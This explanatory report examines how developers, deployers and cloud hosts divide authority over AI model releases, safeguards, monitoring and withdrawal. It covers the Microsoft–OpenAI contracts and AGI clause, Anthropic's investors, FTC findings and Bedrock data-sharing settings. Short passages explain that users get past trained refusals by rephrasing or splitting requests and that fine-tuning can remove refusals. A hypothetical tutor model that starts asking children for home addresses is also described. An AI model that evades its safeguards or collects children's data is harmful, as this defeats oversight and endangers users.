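# Who Decides on Deployment When One Firm Builds an AI Model and Another Ships It

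## What has to be decided between building a model and shipping it?

Many AI products run on a model that the seller did not train. Training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so only a few firms do it. Thousands of others rent or license a finished model and build a product around it, such as a customer-service agent or a medical assistant. Deployment authority is the power to decide whether a model is released, in what form, under what limits, and when to withdraw it. This authority raises few questions when one company both trains and ships the model, but when two or three companies share the work, they have to divide the authority too. Most of the contracts that divide it are unpublished.

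### The firms in the chain

The developer is the firm that trains the model, such as OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) or Meta (Llama). A deployer is a firm or public body that puts another firm's model into its own product or service. Often a distributor, usually a cloud company, hosts the model on its servers and sells deployers access to it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure among the hosts. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from just over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year.

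After the deployer comes the user, who types the question or sets the task. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add the recipient, who feels the effects of the AI but had no part in producing them, such as a job applicant whose CV a model has ranked. They also point out that a chain can contain several deployers, working one after another or side by side. The EU AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly, for whoever uses a finished AI system. Reed and colleagues call this wording unhelpful.

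One firm can hold several of these roles. Google trains Gemini and also runs Vertex AI, a cloud service that hosts other developers' models. OpenAI trains GPT models and operates a store where other people offer applications built on them. Anthropic sells access to Claude and runs its own Claude chatbot. So whether Google is a developer or a distributor depends on the product.

### Weights, access and safeguards

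A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Most deployers have API access rather than a copy of the weights, which means their software sends requests to a server that someone else runs and receives the model's answers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence, which makes the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free for any use.

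Fine-tuning is further training, typically on a much smaller dataset, that changes how an existing model behaves. A tutoring company might fine-tune a model on worked solutions to algebra problems. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training. It does not always require the weights, since some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API while it stays on the developer's servers.

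Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this training is part of the weights, so it goes wherever they go. The filters that screen what users send and what the model returns are usually separate software, as is the monitoring that looks for abuse across many requests, so whoever runs the servers or the app controls them. Engineers use several layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. If a user gets past a trained refusal by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps, a filter may still catch the answer. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals entirely, and it can also weaken them by accident. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data was enough to weaken them.

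### Six decisions

Deployment authority covers at least six decisions. Different firms may make them, and actual deals divide them differently.

1. Whether to release. There are really two releases. The developer makes the model available, and some time later the deployer ships a product. Each firm can normally hold back its own step; whether it can hold back the other's is something the two have to settle between them.

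2. To whom. Developers choose a channel (a chatbot, an API, a gated download for researchers, open weights), and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats that choice as a safety measure in itself, because nobody can revoke an open-weight release. The deployer then picks an audience of its own. It need not match the developer's. Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults, as Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* explains, yet it allows other firms to put Claude into products for minors, on conditions.

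3. With which safeguards. Under those conditions, which Anthropic sets out in guidelines for organisations serving minors, the deployer should add protections suited to its product, for example age verification, content filters and monitoring. Anthropic trains the refusals, and it may also supply a child-safety system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It warns that such measures are "not infallible". Two firms each build part of the protection, and somebody has to judge whether the parts add up.

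4. For which uses. An acceptable-use policy is the set of contract terms that list what a customer may not do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibitions that bind everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and further guidelines for particular products, including those for minors. Terms like these often travel down the chain, according to *Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm*, because deployers copy them into their agreements with users.

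5. Who watches the traffic. A request passes through the deployer's app and then through the server that runs the model, and the firm at either point may be able to log it, filter it or flag it. A developer that has published the weights sees none of this. Customer checks and usage monitoring then fall to the platforms that distribute the model and to deployers.

6. Who can change or withdraw the model. This covers new versions, altered filters, and the retirement of a model on which somebody's product depends.

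Changes to a live model get less attention than its launch, although they can undo every earlier decision. A deployer may test a model in March and ship it in April, and by September its customers may be using a different one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how far outsiders can detect such changes. It distinguishes changes to the weights, changes to the system around them (standing instructions, filters, the routing of requests between models) and differences at the surface, such as a chatbot that behaves differently from the API of the same name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times. Five of the nine developers in the study documented a way for customers to keep their product on one fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on the server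 is the one in the safety evaluation. The study relied on public documents and ordinary API access, however, so it would miss any private right a large deployer may have to be notified of changes.

### Contract, technical control and law

A firm's authority over any of these decisions can come from a contract, from technical control or from the law.

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 tools they examined, and the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change those terms at any time. These were widely available tools with standard terms. A big deployer can negotiate, though often from a weak position, because there are few developers at the top of the chain and everyone below increasingly relies on them for models and computing power (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and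 General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* also argues that copyright largely does not cover weights or outputs, which leaves it unclear whether a model licence licenses anything.

Technical control depends on who holds the weights and who runs the servers. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, slow it down, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or retire the model. Once another party downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. A firm that builds on a proprietary API controls its prompts, the material it feeds in and the guardrails around each request, but not the weights, the updates or the provider's logging, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The provider's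 usage policy becomes "a document, not a control" when the model is open-weight, according to the same book.

The law can impose a duty on a firm regardless of its contracts, sometimes even when the firm has no technical means of carrying it out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a product built on another firm's model as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did, with different parties holding rights in different layers. According to the paper, recording one firm as the owner of the finished product does not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control. Not all statutes follow that principle.

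The three can be separate, as in this hypothetical case. A small company sells a maths tutor to schools for pupils aged eleven and twelve. It licenses the model from a developer, and a cloud company holds the weights and runs the servers. After an unannounced update, the tutor starts asking pupils where they live.

The licence allows the developer to suspend any product that puts children at risk, but the developer's staff cannot reach the servers. Only the cloud company's engineers can restore the previous version or cut the model off. The tutoring company has duties under children's privacy law because its product is now collecting home addresses, but it can do little more than take its own app offline or rush out a crude filter. It cannot repair the model. Parts of this scenario resemble real terms. Anthropic makes organisations that serve minors responsible for complying with laws such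 as the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, audits them periodically, and may suspend or terminate accounts that keep breaking the rules.

Suppose instead that the tutoring company had received the weights and ran the model on its own machines. It could go back to the old version within the hour, or decline to. The developer could no longer enforce a suspension on its own. It could only demand one and then sue. The legal duty would stay with the same party. In both cases, the firm that runs the servers decides what happens that evening. The contract and the statute matter mainly beforehand, as threats, or afterwards, when the parties argue over who had the right to do what.

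### Who knows what

Whoever decides also needs to know enough to decide well, and a contract cannot fully ensure this. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use the models. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. In the tutor example, the developer's tests may show that the model's refusals weaken in very long conversations, while the tutoring company may know that pupils talk to it for hours on the night before an exam. Neither fact looks alarming on its own, so someone has to combine them to recognize the risk.

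Nobody may ever bring together what the firms know about a model's risks. Firms keep what they know to themselves for commercial reasons. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the combination of two firms' work and appear only in use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) follows the information through one chain under the EU AI Act. A model developer passes documentation to a bank, which builds recruitment software and writes instructions for its human resources department. That department must be able to explain to a rejected applicant what role the AI played. Anything the developer left out of its documentation will also be missing from that explanation.

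The developer's knowledge is incomplete, too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a capability evaluation gives a lower bound, because someone with better prompts or tools may get more out of the model than the testers did. Deployers could fill part of the gap with their own tests, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking, or that forbid competitive use in ways that may deter independent testers.

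Anthropic tells its API customers that they are "best positioned" to deal with the risks of their own deployments, since they control the product's design and its user base. The customer plainly does know the pupils better, but this view is also convenient for a developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites signs that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this works badly when the people responsible for a risk lack practical control over it.

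The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a more even-handed rule, under which each task goes to whichever firm has the information and means to do it, and developers pass on what downstream firms need. This works for tasks that one firm can do alone, such as the developer testing for knowledge of weapons or the deployer checking ages. The decision to release can't be divided this way. Whether eleven-year-olds should have this tutor depends both on how the model behaves in the third hour of a conversation and on what eleven-year-olds say to it by then. The developer may know only the first, and the deployer only the second.

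## What control do licensing and investment deals give each firm?

When the developer and the deployer each hold half of the relevant knowledge, they still have to agree on who may approve a release and who may stop one, and their contracts are the obvious place to look for those terms. Microsoft has signed a series of contracts with OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google have bought large stakes in Anthropic. Most of what the public knows about the Microsoft terms comes from short announcements, interviews and court testimony. For *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, read internal files from all these companies but had to redact or anonymise much of what they found. In October 2026 Anthropic filed some of its investors' contracts with the US securities regulator, with large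 parts blacked out. These sources show fairly well who may sell a model and on whose servers, but much less about who may hold one back.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's Azure business became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercialising them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

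Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse any licence that ran against its mission. By his account, OpenAI could withhold individual models from Microsoft, its investor. Brockman added that Microsoft owned a significant minority stake and had a right to a seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but had not yet used that right.

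In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3, its language model of that year, to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, but OpenAI went on selling access to GPT-3 through its own API, which ran on Azure. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that the licence gave the company unique access to GPT-3's underlying code (Cai, 2020). That access would let Microsoft run and adapt the model itself, unless the licence forbade it. Neither company revealed the details.

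Microsoft soon wanted more than one licence at a time, so it sought to secure access to the intellectual property (IP) that the partnership produced. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies, that Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for its own researchers and one for OpenAI. In an April 2022 email, while preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

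The $10 billion deal followed in January 2023, and Microsoft announced that Azure would run all of OpenAI's work, from research to the API. That November, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Nadella said in an interview that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, the computing power and the data. If that was accurate, the option Brockman described in 2019 had become much narrower, because Microsoft would hardly need permission for each model if it could keep developing OpenAI's technology without OpenAI. However, both men had reason to reassure their audiences, and neither was quoting a contract.

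### The October 2025 terms and the April 2026 amendment

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Microsoft held about 27% of the reorganised company, but OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it.

The two firms signed a new agreement at the same time, and OpenAI (2025) published a summary. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Research also included models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI. It did not include model weights, model architecture,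 or the code for running and fine-tuning a model, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. Those rights are the best public evidence that Microsoft may alter OpenAI's models as well as resell them. The summary mentions one limit on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP. If Microsoft used it to build AGI before anyone had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to thresholds on computing power, set well above the systems used to train the leading models at the time.

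The summary also lists several things OpenAI could "now" do, which suggests that earlier contracts had restricted them. OpenAI could release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and develop some products jointly with other companies. So before October 2025, an investor's contract had apparently limited whether OpenAI could publish a model's weights. That is real control over a release, though nothing indicates that safety was the reason. The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own or with others. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

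Six months later the two firms changed the deal again. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* summarises reporting by The Information that OpenAI planned to sell its products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft feared this would breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the solution themselves. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI may also license them to others. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, but they ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them.

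The table sets out who could do what at each stage, as far as public statements show.

| Stage | Use | Host | Modify | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 investment | Microsoft, for whatever OpenAI chose to license | Azure only | Not disclosed | OpenAI, model by model, on Brockman's account |
| 2020 GPT-3 licence | Microsoft in its own products; others through OpenAI's API | Azure | Microsoft had the code; its rights to change it were not disclosed | OpenAI, for API customers; not disclosed for Microsoft |
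| 2023 investment | Microsoft; OpenAI's own customers | Azure only | Microsoft, on Nadella's account | OpenAI, on reaching AGI |
| October 2025 terms | Microsoft through 2032, including post-AGI models | Azure for API products; any cloud for the rest | Microsoft has rights to weights and fine-tuning code | OpenAI, for research methods only, after AGI or 2030 |
| April 2026 amendment | Microsoft through 2032, no longer exclusively | Any cloud, Azure first | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

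### The AGI clause as a right to withhold

Microsoft's original licence covered only technology short of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the wording on OpenAI's website over seven years and says the clause would have voided all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 phrase "pre-AGI technologies" also fits a narrower reading, under which Microsoft would have kept the older models and lost only the new ones. On both readings, OpenAI could withhold its most powerful system from Microsoft by establishing that the system was AGI, regardless of how much Microsoft had invested.

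This right was a crude safety measure. It applied at a single threshold, so it did not cover a model that was dangerous but well short of AGI. It also offered no intermediate option, such as letting Microsoft ship a model only if it added filters.

The threshold may not have measured capability in the charter's sense. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Suppose OpenAI had trained a model in 2024 that could help someone design a pathogen but had no prospect of earning anything like that sum. Under the reported definition, the clause would have given OpenAI no grounds to keep that model from Microsoft, while a harmless but very profitable model would have met the threshold. This definition makes sense as protection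 for investors, who could not lose access to the technology until it could repay them in full.

Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI had previously needed no outside confirmation. The terms also greatly reduced the effect of a declaration. Once verified, it would end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to research methods, but Microsoft would keep its access to the models, because the licence now included post-AGI models through 2032. On the published terms, OpenAI gave up its right to withhold its strongest models from Microsoft in October 2025. That right was the part of the clause that mattered most for deployment, and OpenAI lost it before April 2026, when most commentary says the clause ended.

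The terms removed in April mainly concerned money and exclusivity. On February 27, 2026, the companies had jointly stated that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. The April announcement does not mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Verge and The Decoder reached the same conclusion. They are very probably right, although neither company said so plainly in the announcement.

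The April terms cover "models and products" but do not mention research, so an outsider cannot tell whether Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods still end in 2030. The October terms counted a model meant only for internal use as research. If that classification still applies, then once Microsoft's research rights expire, OpenAI could withhold a model from Microsoft by never planning to release it. OpenAI would then also have to give up selling the model to anyone else.

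### The missing guardrails

The guardrail wording from October 2025 is the only safety condition on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in either summary. OpenAI did not explain what would make guardrails "appropriate" or who would judge that. The wording might have let OpenAI set conditions on how Microsoft deployed a post-AGI model, or it might only have been a promise by Microsoft to take care.

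The phrase does not appear in the April 2026 announcement or in Microsoft's copy of the terms, which matches OpenAI's almost word for word. The companies described the new deal as an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change, so the condition may still bind Microsoft. But the condition applied to post-AGI models. If the contract no longer depends on whether a model is AGI, nobody can say which models the condition covers, and the lawyers may well have removed it for that reason. No public document settles the matter, so outsiders cannot reliably cite the guardrails as a current limit on what Microsoft may ship until one of the companies publishes the clause.

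### Amazon and Google as owners of Anthropic

Anthropic's two largest cloud partners, Amazon and Google, together own more than a quarter of the company but cannot vote any of their shares. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon had paid about $18 billion for its stake and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion in a private sale alongside the public offering. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares. It can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, a limit it chose not to waive.

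All of these shares belong to a non-voting class called Class N. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes the holders of this class as primarily "strategic business partners". The shares generally become voting stock only if the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Amazon and Google have no vote in electing directors, and Amazon had no shareholder vote when it reported a flaw in an Anthropic model in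 June 2026.

The commercial ties are much tighter than one would expect from the voting rights. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. It owes Microsoft a further $44.9 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), which notes that Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. All three companies sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. Anthropic earned roughly 44% of its revenue through their marketplaces from January to September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it must have fallen in the third quarter.

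Anthropic warns its shareholders that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It says these partners can see some of its prices and commercial terms, may learn things that help their own models compete with Claude, and may put their own need for computing power first. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the investment stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

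Some of the contracts behind these figures are now public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits in the October filing, including financing agreements with Amazon and Google that make some of the money depend on milestones. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's milestones are based on units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets.

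### What the FTC staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents, which gave its staff access that no journalist has had. The companies supplied documents until that September. The resulting report, published in January 2025, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. To protect trade secrets, it usually attributes a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. It also predates the changes from October 2025 onward that are described above.

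The staff found at least one partnership that let the cloud company's top executives advise the developer, and at least one that entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice of a release is useful, but it does not alone allow the cloud company to refuse the release. The matters on which one cloud company could give input are redacted. The staff note that these consultation rights vary in how far the companies have used them and in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations.

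The staff could say more about boards because the facts were already public. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in July 2024. One person had also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

The exclusivity rights come closest to control over releases. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better version for direct customers of its own API. One cloud company described getting new models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers as its "core ask". Such a parity term governs when and where a model appears, which protects the cloud company from being second to market, but it does not cover whether the model is fit to ship.

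The staff also found several ways in which knowledge passes from one firm to the other. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, sometimes with the right to test it or sell it. At least one placed employees inside the partner's teams, and a company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. In principle, a cloud company with this much access could narrow the knowledge gap between developers and deployers, but the files the staff describe are mostly about catching up with competitors and planning data centres.

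### Formal rights and leverage

Investing in a model's developer gives a firm little formal say over when the model is released. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI and holds about 27% of a company that a foundation controls. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic and have no votes. In return for their money, the investors received access to models, a share of revenue and, in some deals, exclusivity. Microsoft's licence lets it put OpenAI's models into its own products, and for years its exclusivity kept them off rival clouds. Both are forms of deployment authority, but neither lets Microsoft block a model because it is dangerous.

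Parity and "ship first" terms could in theory let a partner block a launch. If a developer may not launch before its model is on the partner's cloud, it has to wait when the partner's engineers are late or its managers are unwilling. The April 2026 terms free OpenAI from launching on Azure first if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Taken literally, this exception requires both conditions, so Microsoft could hold up a product by declining to support capabilities it was able to support. This is the only wording in the published terms that might let Microsoft delay an OpenAI release, but one line in a blog post is weak evidence of what the contract allows, and the full contract presumably sets deadlines.

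An investor can influence who oversees a developer's releases without having a contractual right to do so. In the days after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella's opinion of possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, citing their ties to competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom OpenAI later appointed. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored all of this advice, and as a matter of law that seems right. Still, OpenAI was running on Microsoft's servers at the time, and few other shareholders without a vote would have been asked.

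Computing power and revenue probably matter more than personal influence, and they mostly push towards release. Anthropic owes its three cloud suppliers at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, so it has to sell a lot of Claude. If part of Google's funding depends on revenue, a long delay for extra safety testing could cost Anthropic an instalment as well as sales. This is an inference from the incentives, since the targets are secret and no public record shows Google using them this way. It would be hard to leave Anthropic short of cash. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Chips are harder to replace than money, and a cloud company that put its own needs first could slow a launch without formally objecting.

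The clouds also depend on the AI developers. They are counting on years of payments from Anthropic, and a cloud without the leading models loses customers to one that has them. OpenAI used this leverage in 2026, when it wanted to sell on Amazon's cloud despite an exclusive right held by Microsoft. After some weeks of negotiation, Microsoft gave up the right. In return, it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share, reportedly 20%, of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The contract was the starting point for the negotiation, but the outcome depended a good deal on each firm's alternatives.

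None of these documents shows that Microsoft, Amazon or Google may block a release it considers unsafe, or that OpenAI or Anthropic may stop a partner from shipping a model the partner already has the right to use. Microsoft and OpenAI did set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models before release, but neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions it. For Anthropic, the lack of disclosure is slightly more informative, because US securities rules allow a company to redact only terms that are confidential and not material to investors, and a right for Amazon to block Claude would surely be material. The redacted passages in the financing agreements are therefore unlikely to contain such a right. A term about withdrawing an unsafe model would most naturally be in the agreements under which cloud providers resell Claude, but those agreements do not appear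 in Rijo's account of the 33 exhibits.

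## Who controls a model that runs on another firm's cloud?

Cloud companies keep their resale agreements with AI developers private, but they publish terms and settings for the customers who rent the models. Outsiders can use these to work out whose engineers run a model, whose staff may read a suspicious prompt, and whose permission a customer needs to turn off a filter. The answers differ between clouds, and sometimes between two models on the same cloud, and they change quickly. In June 2026 Amazon began requiring customers to let it send their prompts for Anthropic's strongest models to Anthropic, but it had dropped the requirement by September.

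### One model, several routes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude through Bedrock, Google through its Agent Platform, and Microsoft through Foundry. Bedrock and Foundry also offer OpenAI's models. The table compares these routes with the developer's own API. "Likely" marks an inference, usually based on who runs the servers.

| Route | Runs the servers | Sees stored prompts | Sets the filters | Can suspend a customer | Can retire the model |
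|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer, unless the customer has zero retention | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | AWS, at Anthropic's request in one case |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, mostly through automated checks | Unclear | AWS | Likely AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Likely Google | Unclear; the data stays in Google Cloud | Anthropic | Likely both | Likely Google |
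| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Likely Anthropic | Likely Anthropic |
| OpenAI models in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft; customers can adjust them | Microsoft | Likely Microsoft |

The cloud on which a model is offered does not reliably show who controls it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure servers and assures customers that these models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. For Claude, which is offered in the same catalogue, Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. This means that Anthropic runs the model and handles the data on the customer's behalf.

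According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose to have Claude hosted on Azure infrastructure or on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic operates both options. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Azure hardware processes the prompts under the first option, while data may leave Azure under the second. Microsoft bills the customer through Azure either way. A bank could therefore buy a GPT model and Claude from the same menu and pay for both on one invoice, while Microsoft monitors its use of GPT and Anthropic monitors its use of Claude.

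AWS customers have a similar choice between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles stored data just as it does for its own API.

Both Anthropic and AWS can suspend a Claude customer on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller, so the customer accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. Those terms let Anthropic suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy, or end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its questions about how they use a model. But AWS manages the accounts, so Anthropic probably has to ask AWS to carry out a suspension. AWS withdrew a whole model, Claude Fable 5, from all users on June 12, 2026, because Anthropic asked it to.

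Anthropic keeps more direct control over the filters. When AWS announced Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards would divert harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable comes with these safeguards on Bedrock too, and Anthropic decides how strict they are. In September, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions for Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

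### Covered Models

Anthropic's most demanding conditions apply to what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines them as models whose capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. Anthropic decides which models qualify, and it publishes no numerical threshold. By December 2026 it had designated six:

- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9
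- Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on August 31
- Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9

Each Fable model has the same underlying model as the Mythos of the same number, with extra safeguards, mainly against cyber and biological misuse. Any business can buy Fable, but only partners Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

The main rule concerns zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after the model answers. Many businesses had this for earlier Claude models. For Covered Models, the default is to store prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then delete them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. Automated systems screen the stored data. A customer can keep zero retention for its older models but has to use Covered Models from a separate workspace or, in Foundry, a separate Azure subscription.

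Anthropic states that these policies "follow the model", including onto other companies' clouds. This is an unusually clear example of a developer setting terms for a distributor. AWS may run the servers and manage the customer relationship, but to sell Fable it must store the prompts or get an exception from Anthropic.

### What changed on Bedrock in 2026

Until June 2026, data that customers sent to any model on Bedrock stayed inside the AWS boundary, and the model's developer never saw it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. This assurance had helped Bedrock pass the legal and security reviews that large companies carry out before adopting a product.

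Fable 5 arrived on June 9 with a different condition. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* describes four settings that a customer could choose:

- `none`: AWS stores nothing and shares nothing.
- `default`: the model's usual policy applies. AWS may store data, but the developer does not receive it.
- `provider_data_share`: AWS may store data and share it with the developer.
- `inherit`: the project takes the account's setting, and the account takes the model's.

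Each model also had a list of permitted settings, called `allowed_modes`. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the list contained only `provider_data_share`. A customer who wanted either model had to turn that setting on with a command, because the AWS console had no button for it. Bedrock blocked requests made under any other setting. Customers could limit the change to one project, and sharing applied only to models that required it, so a company could use Fable 5 in one project without sharing its Opus 4.8 traffic.

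Anthropic would then receive the prompts and answers and keep them for up to 30 days for "trust and safety purposes". AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". On June 10, AWS also added a contract term requiring customers to consent to the transfer of their content and metadata to Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

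A version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* from before Fable 5.1 conflicts with this account, because it says that data from Bedrock "stays in AWS". Anthropic may have revised that page over the summer. AWS's launch post, settings and contract are better evidence for June, because all three required customers to agree to the transfer.

The transfer requirement did not last. ConductAtlas (2026) shows that the consent clause was removed between the August 20 and September 1 versions of the AWS terms. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with a new setting, `aws_review`. According to AWS's launch post, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, Amazon's own personnel would do the human review and customers did not have to share anything with Anthropic.

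The current documentation extends this to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, which the developer makes "a condition of access". The old `provider_data_share` setting still works, so customers who chose it in June don't need to change it, but nobody now uses the permission it gives. AWS ranks its settings from least to most permissive, and customers whose setting is below `aws_review` still cannot use Fable.

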